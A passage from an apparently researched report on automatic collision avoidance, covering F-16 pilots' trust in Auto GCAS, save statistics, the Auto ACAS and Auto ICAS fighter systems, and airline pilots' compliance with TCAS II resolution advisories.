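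Koltai and colleagues report on the same 15 pilots. Those who respected the engineers and managers behind Auto GCAS said they had trusted the system more, even before flying it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

Eleven of the pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph of trust against the system's capability as they perceived it, with a diagonal line where the two matched. They tended to start below the line, trusting Auto GCAS less than they thought its capability warranted, and to end only slightly below it. The pilots described this remaining scepticism as part of their training. Because the graph used perceived capability, a pilot who overestimated Auto GCAS could have marked a point on the line and still trusted it too much.

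The researchers also asked how much autonomy the pilots would be comfortable with, on a ten-level scale. At level one, the human does everything up to handing the computer a task to carry out. At level ten, the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the human. Most pilots (64%) chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto GCAS chose the lowest levels.

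Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who had worked on the system may have been biased in its favour. The engineers had also tuned it to what test pilots found comfortable, so it was likely to suit them.

Even so, the interviews contained some warnings about how other pilots might react. Nearly every pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in a CFIT accident, yet a number of them described Auto GCAS as good for their colleagues without mentioning their own safety. Pilots who think only other people need the system have little reason to keep it switched on. There was also gossip that Auto GCAS had failed in crashes, although none of the crashed aircraft carried it, and some pilots believed they had flown it when they had flown a different system with a similar name.

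### Three years of surveys and interviews

From 2015 to 2018 researchers from AFRL and Ho's university studied operational F-16 pilots. They planned visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and they released the first survey in April 2015, about seven months after the Air Force began fielding the system. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, describe the first-year interviews as semistructured, meaning that the interviewers had set topics but could follow up on the answers. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, gives the findings for each year:

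| Year | Survey respondents | Interviews | Trust | "Activation rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The surveys and interviews total 721, but Lyons puts the whole sample at about 500 F-16 pilots, so many must have taken part more than once, either by doing both the survey and the interview or by returning in a later year.

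The activation rates almost certainly measure the share of pilots who had ever experienced a takeover. About 12% of the 142 pilots in the first survey reported one, which fits the rough figure of 10%, and Lyons links the later increases to pilots' growing direct experience of the system. That share grows as pilots fly longer with the system, so the rise to 34% doesn't mean that Auto GCAS was activating more often.

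The third-year figure gives a rough idea of how often takeovers happened. If they come at random at a rate of $r$ per flight hour, the share of pilots who have had at least one after $T$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-rT}$$

A share of 34% makes $rT$ about 0.42. The number of hours pilots had flown with the system by then is unknown, but if the average was between 200 and 800, takeovers came about once every 500 to 2,000 hours. That range includes the worst case in the Section 1 table, in which nearly all takeovers were needless. Fighters face more real threats than the table assumes, so the true share of needless takeovers was probably lower.

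Most takeovers were still not confirmed rescues. If the 34% applies to the 77 survey respondents, about 26 of them had experienced a takeover. By January 2020 the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving ten people across its whole F-16 fleet, according to Asia Times. In many of the other cases the pilot would probably have pulled up a moment later, as one would expect when the system waits until the last 1.5 seconds. Pilots nevertheless reported very high trust, and it may have been enough that they could see why the system had acted.

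### Units that flew with it off

Policies varied between units in the first year. Lyons reports that some units flew with Auto GCAS off and that pilots turned it off for formation flights and "BDC", which probably stands for battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another aircraft to inspect it. Pilots probably turned it off in these cases because a sudden roll and 5-g pull beside another aircraft could cause a midair collision. The designers had intended the system not to interfere with close formation flying, but at that stage squadrons had little evidence of this beyond the designers' assurances.

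The protection lost this way depends on which hours pilots flew without the system. The fleet-wide formula in Section 1 gives every flight hour the same risk. A battle damage check at medium altitude in daylight probably carries much less risk of hitting the ground than a mock dogfight, so switching the system off for a few minutes would add little risk if the pilot remembers to switch it back on. A unit that left it off for everything lost all of its protection. There is no published figure for how many units did this or how many were still doing it in the third year, although that would be a better measure of acceptance than any survey answer.

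### What changed pilots' minds

Trust started low partly because the system made many errors early on, which left pilots uncertain about it. According to Lyons, the effect of an error on trust depended on what pilots blamed for it and whether they had technical information about it. A pilot who learns that a faulty sensor caused a pull-up can still trust the system when the sensor is working, but without that explanation the pilot could come to distrust the whole system. Pilots knew little about Auto GCAS in the first year, and both good and bad stories about it circulated. Those who saw benefits in it trusted it more, and trust was also related to the perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine will perform almost flawlessly.

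The first save, over Syria, helped pilots accept the system even in the first year. Lyons calls a save on 5 May 2016 the tipping point. A trainee from an allied air force, call sign Ocho, lost consciousness in a hard turn over the south-western United States while practising air combat against an instructor in another F-16. According to a timeline on the website Fighter Sweep, the aircraft was almost 50 degrees nose-down after 22 seconds and about to go supersonic. The instructor called on the trainee to recover as the aircraft passed 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. Less than two seconds after that, as the instructor called a third time, Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

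At that speed, in a dive of about 55 degrees, the aircraft was losing roughly 900 feet a second. By the pull-out formula in the previous section, a 5-g recovery would take about another 3,800 feet, not counting the time the pull takes to build up. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Ocho told Thuloweit about waking to the instructor's calls and being confused for about a second before pulling back on the stick. By then the automatic recovery had started.

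The Air Force declassified the cockpit footage. Its release in September 2016 clearly showed the public what would have happened without the system, according to *Automation saves another pilot* from AOPA, the main American association of private pilots. Lyons said that by the third year the video had become "kind of legendary" among F-16 pilots, and that the rescue of a student and an instructor "sealed the deal".

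Pilots seem to have found one video more persuasive than the 1,670 successful test recoveries the engineers had already flown. One reason may be that the video undermined the idea that only weak pilots fly into the ground. Ocho usually got tunnel vision before passing out, which gives a pilot time to ease off the turn, but had no warning that day, so any pilot watching could imagine being in the same position.

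Even in the third year, most pilots had never experienced an automatic takeover. They became familiar with the recovery manoeuvre through the Pilot Activated Recovery System, a mode that pilots trigger themselves. It is meant for pilots who realise they have lost track of which way is up. Fighter pilots had long wanted something like it. The F-16 pilot who describes it for Fighter Sweep had been disoriented in flight, and had a friend who ejected seconds before hitting the water at night. In the second year, instructors told pilots to use the mode in training, and by the third year some had used it on operations, which Lyons found also increased their trust in Auto GCAS. Using the mode taught pilots what the roll and pull feel like, but not whether the system would detect a threat or how well it would time a takeover, so it is weaker evidence for the fully automatic mode than pilots may have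 felt it was.

Pilots also came to understand the system better as their units added it to the training curriculum, which seems to have reduced the effect of a new source of nuisance activations. Pilots were increasingly worried about this source, which Lyons does not identify, in the second year. In the third year, trust was already very high, although a fix was still on its way. Lyons's explanation is that pilots understood the nuisance, could predict it and had some control over what the system did. A count of nuisance activations would miss this, because a nuisance that pilots expect probably damages trust much less than one that surprises them.

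### How much weight the study can bear

The samples shrank every year, and the survey fell from 142 respondents to 77 by the third year. If sceptics were more likely to stop answering, average trust would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. For example, if 57 of the first 142 respondents (40%) had trusted the system and only sceptics had dropped out, 57 of the remaining 77 (74%) would have trusted it. That is the extreme case, and the interview samples shrank a little less than the survey samples, but nothing published rules out a smaller effect of this kind.

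The published summary describes pilots' self-reported trust in words such as "moderate" and "very high" but gives no scores. Pilots in this small community had heard the same few stories, so the 77 favourable answers in the third year were far from independent. The study had no comparison group and cannot separate the effects of the saves, the training, the pilot-activated mode and the technical corrections, which all came within three years.

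The researchers were trying to improve the system while they measured opinions of it. They passed their results to its engineers, and some of the researchers worked for AFRL, which had helped to develop it. ASASI lists the extensive interviews and surveys among the things that built trust. A pilot whose complaint leads to a fix has good reason to think better of the system, but pilots whom nobody consulted might not have accepted it as quickly.

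Trust probably did rise substantially, given the strong early opposition and how much pilots had since learned about the system. The study is a much weaker basis for predicting how pilots would respond to a similar system that had made no dramatic rescues, or one that nobody fixed when they complained.

### Trusting it too much

Three of the 15 test pilots thought Auto GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and two of those three had known the system for a long time and had seen other pilots change. One admitted to feeling more comfortable flying lower with it, according to Koltai and colleagues. Fighter pilots look for an advantage in every piece of equipment, so it is hardly surprising that some would take more risk when they have a rescue system.

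Test pilots disagreed about the chevrons because pilots could also use them to judge how low to fly. Pilots who helped develop the system typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on. Supporters argued that the chevrons let pilots recover on their own before the system steps in. Koltai and colleagues suggested settling the question with a simulator experiment that would compare how low some pilots flew with chevrons and others flew without them.

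Operational pilots liked the chevrons from the first year because they made the system predictable. By the third year, units had made them part of training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives at a ground target while firing the gun. Lyons lists this as a sign of acceptance, but it is also very close to what the test pilots had feared. Strafing becomes safer if pilots use the chevrons as a reminder to break off the attack, but pilots who keep firing until the chevrons almost meet give up a safety margin they used to keep and rely on a display that may not warn them when the system has gone to standby.

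Novice F-16 pilots may be the most prone to complacency, since they reported more potential for it than experienced pilots did. These are self-reported attitudes, and a novice who admits to the temptation may still fly carefully. However, new pilots now learn to fly the F-16 with Auto GCAS installed, so a growing share of F-16 pilots will never have flown the aircraft without it. The test pilots expected younger pilots to accept the system faster than the older "fly-by-the-seat-of-your-pants" generation, but younger pilots' ease with automation could also make them slower to question it.

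### Saves and crashes

AFRL's latest published count is 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. One aircraft had two people aboard. The Air Force Safety Center decides whether a takeover counts as a save after a review of the flight data that can take up to three months.

In 2006 the Pentagon forecast that the system would save 11 pilots and 17 F-16s by 2025. By 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the system, the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the rest of the fleet's service life, according to Air Combat Command. Both forecasts include fewer pilots than aircraft, presumably because some pilots would eject. At those ratios, a fleet that lost 10 aircraft would lose about seven pilots. The actual number of pilots saved, 11, counts everyone aboard, so it may include a few who would have survived by ejecting, though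 an unconscious pilot cannot eject.

Auto GCAS also saved aircraft faster than the business case predicted, with ten saves in under six years against a forecast of just over one a year. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that some of these pilots would have recovered without help, or that pilots with Auto GCAS were flying into trouble more often. Since any of these would raise the count, the number of saves cannot show whether pilots have become more reckless. The number of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground would be a better guide.

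Kevin Price, an AFRL fighter specialist and former F-16 pilot, says the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Air Force's F-16s of the Block 40 and 50 production series. If he is right, that is evidence against a large increase in risky flying. But even if no equipped F-16 had crashed and the system had succeeded ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%. Ten successes would be consistent with the 98% figure from the test programme, but too few to confirm it.

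The crashes that Auto GCAS's supporters cite mostly involve aircraft that did not have it. The test squadron at Edwards named an auditorium after Major Aaron George, who died with the photographer Judson Brohmer when their F-16 flew into the ground in 2001. The squadron's commander told Thuloweit that an automatic recovery could have saved them. The pilot in the second save wrote to thank the AFRL team and mentioned knowing the pilots who had died in the two most recent F-16 crashes. In the letter, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot wrote that both might have lived if the Air Force had introduced the system earlier.

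Older F-16s went without protection longer because their analogue flight control computers could not run the software. In 2016 the Edwards squadron was testing digital cards that would let those computers run it. None of these accounts describes a crash in which the pilot had switched off a working system, which would be the clearest evidence of the harm disuse causes.

### Adoption beyond the F-16

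The Air Force's success with the F-16 made it easier to bring the system to other aircraft. AFRL says the system was introduced on the F-35 in 2019, and DVIDS (2024), the US military's media service, says it will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

The US Navy, which had at first turned down an automatic system because of the Super Hornet's clean record, took much longer. In 2018 the House Armed Services Committee added a provision to the defence bill telling the Navy to install one, and the Navy ordered the programme's manager, Captain David Kindley, to pursue it. According to Defense Daily, Kindley told reporters that installation would not be difficult because the Super Hornet already had terrain warning software, but that testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". Congress's demand then went largely unanswered for years, Aviation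 Week reports.

On 15 October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, an electronic warfare version of the Super Hornet, crashed into terrain near Mount Rainier in Washington state, killing both crew members. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy wrote that Auto GCAS could have prevented "multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the Navy's earlier reasoning, partly because the earlier claim covered only the Super Hornet, while the new one includes the older Hornets, several of which the Navy and Marine Corps lost between 2010 and 2016. But years without a crash were weak evidence that the danger had gone, because CFIT accidents are rare in any one fleet.

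In November 2025 the Navy asked industry for a software update to redesign the digital map computer on its F/A-18s and EA-18s, as Everstine reports in *U.S. Navy Moves Ahead With Auto GCAS For F/A-18s, EA-18s*. By September 2026 the Navy was ready to begin installing Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

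Marine aviators began to press for an automatic system after they saw Auto GCAS save F-16 pilots, according to Naval Aviation News (2026). In November 2025 the Navy announced that the version for the Marines' older Hornets, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System, had been certified. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) reported that fielding would start in early 2026. Canada's Hornets and Australia's Super Hornets and Growlers are also due to receive automatic systems, according to AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

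On 2 December 2026 the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* ("A deal worth tens of millions of dollars") that Israel's defence ministry had also signed a contract for a system that takes control of an F-16 when a crash is imminent, even if the pilot has lost consciousness.

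## Automatic avoidance of midair collisions between fighters

Auto GCAS keeps a fighter from hitting the ground but does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. Midair collisions are the second largest cause of F-16 losses, at about 24%, according to AFRL. FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reports 41 collisions and 89 deaths from 1993 to 2002. In 2000 American and Swedish engineers began studying a counterpart to Auto GCAS, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS). The Air Force's safety centre had asked for such a system to protect fighters, and the Air Force also wanted to fly drones close to crewed aircraft.

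### Why a fighter is harder to avoid than a hill

A system that prevents collisions with the ground can use a stored map because the ground doesn't move, but another fighter's pilot may turn at any moment. Swihart, Griffin and colleagues (2003), in *A System to Prevent Mid Air Collisions*, considered automating the traffic alerts used on airliners, but the alerts trigger while the aircraft are still miles apart, so automating them would make formation flying impossible.

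Each aircraft therefore has to sense the others or learn their positions by data link, a radio connection between their computers. The engineers chose a data link because it was available and cheap, and acknowledged that they had not chosen it for its performance. Aircraft can use the link to send each other their planned escapes, so that both aircraft in a potential collision can move. The link gives no protection against an aircraft that doesn't carry it, and Swihart and colleagues expected it to break down in large groups. Radar can locate an unequipped aircraft, but the software then has to estimate where its pilot will go.

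Some simple mechanics shows what two aircraft gain by cooperating. An aircraft that pulls $n$ times the force of gravity for $t$ seconds moves about $\tfrac{1}{2}ngt^2$ away from its original path. If two aircraft on a collision course pull in opposite directions, the distance between them when they pass is roughly

$$d = n g t^2$$

Two fighters pulling in opposite directions at 5 g each need about 1.1 seconds to open a gap of 60 m. If only one pulls, it needs about 1.6 seconds. If both pull the same way, they may open no gap at all, however hard they pull. An escape that would have worked for either aircraft alone can therefore end in a collision if the other pulls the same way.

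### Waiting until the last escape is about to close

Saab's engineers developed a method that compares the aircraft's escape paths instead of the paths their pilots are flying. Sundqvist and Persson (2002), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering*, explain that an escape is easier to predict because the autopilot flies it in a fixed way, while a pilot could do anything. Each aircraft continually works out its escape path, adds a margin for its wingspan and for errors in its position, and sends the result to the others. The computers choose the escape directions that keep the aircraft furthest apart. The autopilots take over only when the escape paths are about to overlap, because waiting any longer would leave no safe escape.

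Sundqvist and Persson simulated collisions at an altitude of 4,000 m. The times here follow from the distances and speeds they give:

| Encounter | Distance at takeover | Time to collision | Distance at closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both at Mach 0.8 | 1,050 m | 2.0 s | 69 m |
| Crossing, both at Mach 0.8 | 770 m | 2.1 s | 44 m |
| Overtaking, Mach 0.8 behind Mach 0.6 | 170 m | 2.6 s | 61 m |

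The distance at takeover varies sixfold but the time barely changes, so taking over at a fixed distance would work no better for midair collisions than taking over at a fixed height does for dives. The system did not act when the engineers reran the encounters with the aircraft offset by more than 45 m.

Radio delays complicate the choice of escape manoeuvre. Messages took between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds to pass between computers, so each carried a time stamp and a short prediction to let the computers compare the aircraft at the same moment. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a later design that deliberately changes its chosen escape less often, because computers that reconsidered at every step would be responding to choices the others had already dropped. This design picks from nine manoeuvres: seven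 that roll by different amounts and pull 5 g, one that pushes the nose down, and one that continues what the pilot was doing. Each aircraft offers three candidates at a time, which gives 81 combinations for four aircraft. In a near head-on encounter, the software discards the left turns because pilots learn to pass by turning right.

### What counts as a nuisance between fighters

Fighter pilots usually have to stay at least 500 feet apart in practice dogfights, and Turner and colleagues used that rule to decide when the automatic system should take over. If an aggressive escape leaves more than 500 feet between the aircraft, the system interfered with legitimate training, because the pilot could still have kept to the rule unaided. The system should therefore act late enough that the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, but early enough that they don't collide.

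The formula gives a rough estimate of the time available. Two aircraft pulling apart at 5 g each need about 1.8 seconds to open a gap of 500 feet and about 0.6 seconds to open a gap of 50 feet, roughly the length of an F-16. The difference, about 1.2 seconds, is the nuisance budget, slightly less than the 1.5 seconds that test pilots allowed for ground collision avoidance. Position errors and link delays have to fit within that time.

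Formation flying needs a different rule because the pilots intend to be far closer than 500 feet. The software recognises a formation by short range and low closing speed, and it goes on standby between those aircraft. Standby also avoids induced collisions, because when two aircraft are closer together than the error in their measured positions, the computer can't tell which side the other one is on and might turn towards it. In Saab's version, aircraft outside the formation do all the avoiding. Because of the standby, a wingman who drifts into the leader gets no help. In the risk ratio, such a collision is classed as one the system isn't meant to prevent.

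Turner and colleagues rank the system's goals in the same order as Auto GCAS's designers did, with preventing collisions last. Following that ranking, the system does nothing if the paths already overlap when the computers make their final check, because a badly coordinated escape could be worse than none.

### From the first flights to Auto ICAS

On 7 August 2003, two F-16s repeatedly flew towards each other over Edwards, and Auto ACAS separated them every time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*. One of the pilots, Major James Less, was optimistic in predicting that anyone who experienced a takeover would know it had probably saved their life, since even with Auto GCAS most takeovers were not confirmed rescues.

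The results of the whole test programme were mixed. FlightGlobal reports that 343 of 586 simulated collision runs (59%) were successful, but only 38% of those that used two real aircraft. If those percentages cover all the runs, fewer than 30 can have involved two real aircraft, so nearly all the evidence came from flights against a computer-generated target. The team nevertheless said that the system had always prevented a collision, though often with about 100 feet to spare instead of the intended 200, so an unsuccessful run did not mean that the aircraft would have collided. Turner and colleagues mention data link failures, escapes that pilots did not always find acceptable, and trouble with rapidly changing encounters. Auto ACAS also sometimes handed control back with the aircraft upside down and its nose 30 to 40 degrees below the horizon, which at low altitude could lead to a collision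 with the ground.

Engineers put the redesigned software in a training pod, a container on the wingtip that already exchanged position data during mock combat. *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing* (Mowry, 2013) describes tests in which students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew five missions with 29 automatic escapes. The students were impressed by how well the software avoided collisions, but it did not always do what an average pilot would have done, and they reported those cases to the engineers.

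AFRL then combined the ground and air systems into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). The ground system has priority, and the air system rules out any escape that would then require a pull-up to avoid the ground. Lockheed Martin's programme manager explains this in an Aviation Week article that appears in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *aw vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016). Flight tests ran from May 2016 to October 2017.

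Guy Norris of Aviation Week flew on one of the last of these tests, and Grams Luftfartsblogg's *acas for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017) reproduces his account. Two F-16s approached each other head-on between two mountains. They were separated by 1,200 feet vertically for safety, but the computers treated them as being at the same altitude. Both banked right into a climbing 5-g turn, and Norris's aircraft passed between the peak and the other fighter. In a supersonic head-on run, with each aircraft at Mach 1.2, the system would have let them pass 352 feet apart, less than the 500 feet that the nuisance rule requires. On a crossing run, the paths already overlapped, and neither aircraft maneuvered.

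For the nuisance test, the team disconnected the system from the controls and had it sound a tone whenever it would have taken over. Norris's pilot, Major Jameel Janjua, chased the other F-16 through a hard corkscrewing turn and came within 375 feet, closer than he had wanted or the training rule allows. The tone never sounded, but as with Auto GCAS, a short test can't show how often the system would take over needlessly in service.

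### What 166 pilots objected to

In interviews about ground collision avoidance, researchers also asked 131 F-16 pilots from nine units and 35 F-22 pilots from two units about Auto ACAS. The F-16 pilots are probably the 131 whom the Auto GCAS researchers interviewed in their second year. Each pilot read short descriptions of Auto ACAS and of an autonomous wingman, a robotic aircraft that would follow a human leader's orders. The researchers then asked for the biggest barrier to trusting each, allowed more than one answer, and sorted the answers by theme.

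F-16 pilots were mostly concerned about reliability, the data connection and interference. They did not want the system to keep them from getting close enough to practice dogfighting or check another aircraft for battle damage. F-22 pilots also worried about interference, and about being put at a disadvantage in combat. Some pilots feared that an escape maneuver in close formation would steer one aircraft into another. Others doubted that such complex data links and software could be dependable, or asked what would happen with aircraft that lacked the system.

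The engineers had already been working on several of the problems pilots raised. The formation rule addresses the fear of being steered into a wingman, and the training-only design addresses the fear of losing an edge in combat. Turner and colleagues saw no need for Auto ACAS on operational missions, because most Air Force midair collisions happen in training. Other objections were better founded. There were link failures in the 2003 tests, and pilots were right to ask about unequipped aircraft, which the system can protect against only with a cruder prediction.

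Pilots worried about the lack of a human decision-maker in the robotic wingman, but that was not a leading objection to Auto ACAS. They seem to have accepted that a computer might take the controls for a couple of seconds, provided it did so only when a collision was otherwise certain. Many said they would value Auto ACAS as a last resort. But these pilots already flew with ground collision avoidance equipment, and the F-16 pilots were getting used to automatic takeovers. Pilots without that experience might have objected more to the idea of a computer taking control.

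The interviews are weak evidence of how pilots would behave, because the question assumed there was a barrier and the pilots were judging a written description of something they had never flown. After the interviews, an expert showed most of the pilots a test video in which the system separated two aircraft in a fast, close pass, and their trust rose almost at once. The researchers treated this as anecdotal. They recommended also showing pilots videos of failures, since one impressive success could lead people with no experience of a system to trust it too much. The footage that won pilots over to Auto GCAS showed a real rescue rather than a test.

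### Why squadrons do not have it

By 2021 AFRL considered Auto ICAS ready to leave the laboratory except for its data link. Fighters need a fast, encrypted link. The link in the training pod had been good enough for tests, but AFRL could not field it for technical and logistical reasons, and a planned pod upgrade with encryption and F-35 compatibility had been delayed. Kevin Price of AFRL has since said the link must update positions at least 20 times a second, and ideally 40. At 20 updates a second, two fighters meeting head-on at Mach 0.8 each close about 26 m between updates.

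Money and priority were also obstacles. "There is no official requirement for ICAS right now," Lockheed's programme manager says in Norris's *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16*. Fleets therefore don't have to pay for a link, and the lack of one makes the requirement easier to put off.

The Pentagon projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion across the F-16 and F-35 fleets by 2040. A 2017 projection was much larger, at 57 aircraft and 40 pilots, probably because it also counted the ground collisions that Auto GCAS was already preventing on many F-16s. Eighteen aircraft is about one a year, which Price said was the rate at which the Air Force had been losing F-16s in midair collisions, but there had been no such loss since 2016. If the Air Force lost one aircraft a year on average, the chance of a four-year gap would be about 2%,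 or 13% if every collision destroyed two aircraft. The danger may have fallen somewhat, but the gap is too short to show that it has disappeared.

AFRL planned to test Auto ICAS on the F-35 in the summer of 2022, in a programme shared with the United Kingdom, and expected the F-35 to have the same problem with the link. No results from those tests have been published, and as of December 2026 there are no public reports of any squadron flying with Auto ICAS.

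Part of the F-35 work has since shifted to Collision Avoidance Manual Deconfliction, a version in which the pilot does the avoiding. The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025) reports that it was in flight test at Edwards, with Britain paying half the cost. Britain's main concern was an F-35 hitting an airliner, which the automatic system can't prevent because airliners and fighters share no suitable data link. The F-35 programme office has deferred the manual version from its Block 4 upgrade and has set no date for it. Price said the office had come close to dropping it, which would have ended the team's access to test aircraft.

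## Airliner traffic alerts flown by the pilot or the autopilot

Airliners have had a data link suitable for coordinating escape maneuvers for decades, while fighters still lack one. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) uses this link to determine which of two converging aircraft should climb and which should descend. On most airliners the pilot then turns off the autopilot and flies this instruction, called a resolution advisory (RA), by hand. On newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it. Because both groups of crews receive the same instructions, airliners allow a nearly direct comparison between warning pilots and acting for them.

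### From range and closing speed to an instruction

About once a second, TCAS II sends out a radio signal, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the change in distance between replies gives the closing speed. Dividing distance by closing speed gives roughly the time left before the aircraft meet. That sum is misleading for two aircraft that are close together and converging slowly, because a small turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore builds in a minimum distance $D$. For a range $r$ and a closing speed $c$, the time it uses is

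$$\tau = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c}$$

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, an RA requires $\tau$ to fall below 35 seconds, and $D$ is 1.1 nautical miles. Just above 1,000 feet, the $\tau$ threshold is 15 seconds and $D$ is 0.2 miles. Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each reach the 35-second threshold when they are 8.9 miles apart. If one is overtaking the other by 30 knots, they reach it at about 1.25 miles. If $\tau$ were simply distance divided by closing speed, they would not reach it until they were about 0.3 miles apart.

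TCAS II also checks whether the aircraft will be close in altitude when they meet. If they will, its computer simulates a climb and a descent by a model pilot, who starts to respond after five seconds, accelerates at 0.25 g and settles at 1,500 feet a minute. The computer picks the direction that gives more separation, preferring one in which the aircraft do not cross in altitude. It then issues the mildest instruction that achieves the required separation, which is 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude. A traffic advisory (TA) usually comes 10 to 15 seconds before the RA and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare for the RA.

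The model pilot's response determines how much separation an RA can create. If the RA comes $T$ seconds before the aircraft meet, and the pilot of a level aircraft waits $d$ seconds and then accelerates at $a$ to a climb rate $v$, the height gained is

$$h = v\left(T - d - \frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

With 35 seconds left, the model pilot gains about 710 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet, which hardly matters with that much time. With 15 seconds left, the model pilot gains only 210 feet, and a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond gains about 85.

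The computer repeats the calculation every second. If the other aircraft does something unexpected, TCAS II may call for a steeper climb or reverse the instruction, and by then there is less time to act. Pilots have five seconds to begin the first manoeuvre but only 2.5 seconds to respond to a strengthened or reversed RA, according to *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations.

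The computers on the two aircraft also have to select compatible directions. When one selects a climb, it sends a message that rules out a climb for the other. If both select the same direction at the same time, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number switches.

This only works if both crews follow their RAs. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The Russian crew had an RA to climb, but they obeyed a controller who had noticed the conflict late and told them to descend. The cargo crew were also descending, as their RA required. The UN's aviation agency and national authorities then decided that RAs take precedence over controllers' instructions, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023).

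### How often pilots fly the RA correctly

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, checked how well pilots follow that rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit their RAs to the ground, and the recordings contained 1,256 initial RAs, about one every 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years.

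Michalski and Drozdowski looked at each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA began, for the 1,176 RAs that lasted that long. They left out those that only told the pilot to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the recordings did not contain the limits. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* quotes more favourable results from the 2021 edition of the study:

| RAs | Flown correctly | Right direction, too weak | Ignored, excessive or opposite |
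|---|---|---|---|
| All types, Airbus' figures | 58.7% | 29.8% | 11.5% |
| Climb and descend only, Airbus' figures | 33.7% | 44.2% | 22.1% |
| All types, all operators | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Climb and descend only, all operators | 31% | 39% | 30% |

Airbus' percentages match the study's counts for airline and cargo flights combined. The difference comes from leaving out business jets and military aircraft, whose pilots did worse. Pilots of business aircraft flew only 40% of their RAs correctly.

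Michalski and Drozdowski also scored the same RAs more strictly and found that pilots had followed only 38% and flown 34% in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, published by the pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated both figures and called the trend alarming. The 34% is probably misleading, because the strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the final target, however fast the aircraft was climbing or descending when the RA came. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute when its crew get an RA to descend, a pilot who responds exactly like the model pilot will only just have started to descend after eight seconds. The strict method counts that response as too weak, and a pilot one second slower may still be climbing and would count as flying the opposite way. The lenient method, which produced the figures in the table, compares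 the aircraft's vertical speed with what the pilot could have reached by then and allows an error of 300 feet a minute. It counts only 1% of responses as opposite.

Among climbing aircraft that got a resolution advisory (RA) to level off, the share of responses classified as opposite under the strict method fell from 42% after eight seconds to 14% after 16 seconds. Most of the pilots in the 42% were therefore responding late rather than refusing to follow the RA.

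Pilots did much worse on RAs to climb or descend, which require the most from them. Even by the lenient method, they flew only about a third of these correctly, and the share was no higher after 12 seconds. They also flew fewer than half of the strengthened and reversed RAs correctly, although there were only about 30 of those.

The danger this caused is harder to judge. In the close encounters with a single RA to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically in the five cases where the pilot followed it and 250 feet apart in the nine where the pilot did nothing. One pilot who did not respond to a climb RA passed within 24 feet vertically of another aircraft, though possibly almost a mile away horizontally.

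Some F-16 units switched off Auto GCAS, but airline pilots rarely do this with TCAS II. When they neglect it, they mostly respond weakly to its RAs or not at all. A crew can select a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs, and Michalski and Drozdowski found it in use on only 0.6% of airline flights. They thought most of those crews had selected it by mistake. The count excludes short periods and flight below about 10,000 feet, where pilots sometimes choose this mode on purpose to avoid unwanted RAs while landing beside another aircraft.

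### Why pilots depart from RAs

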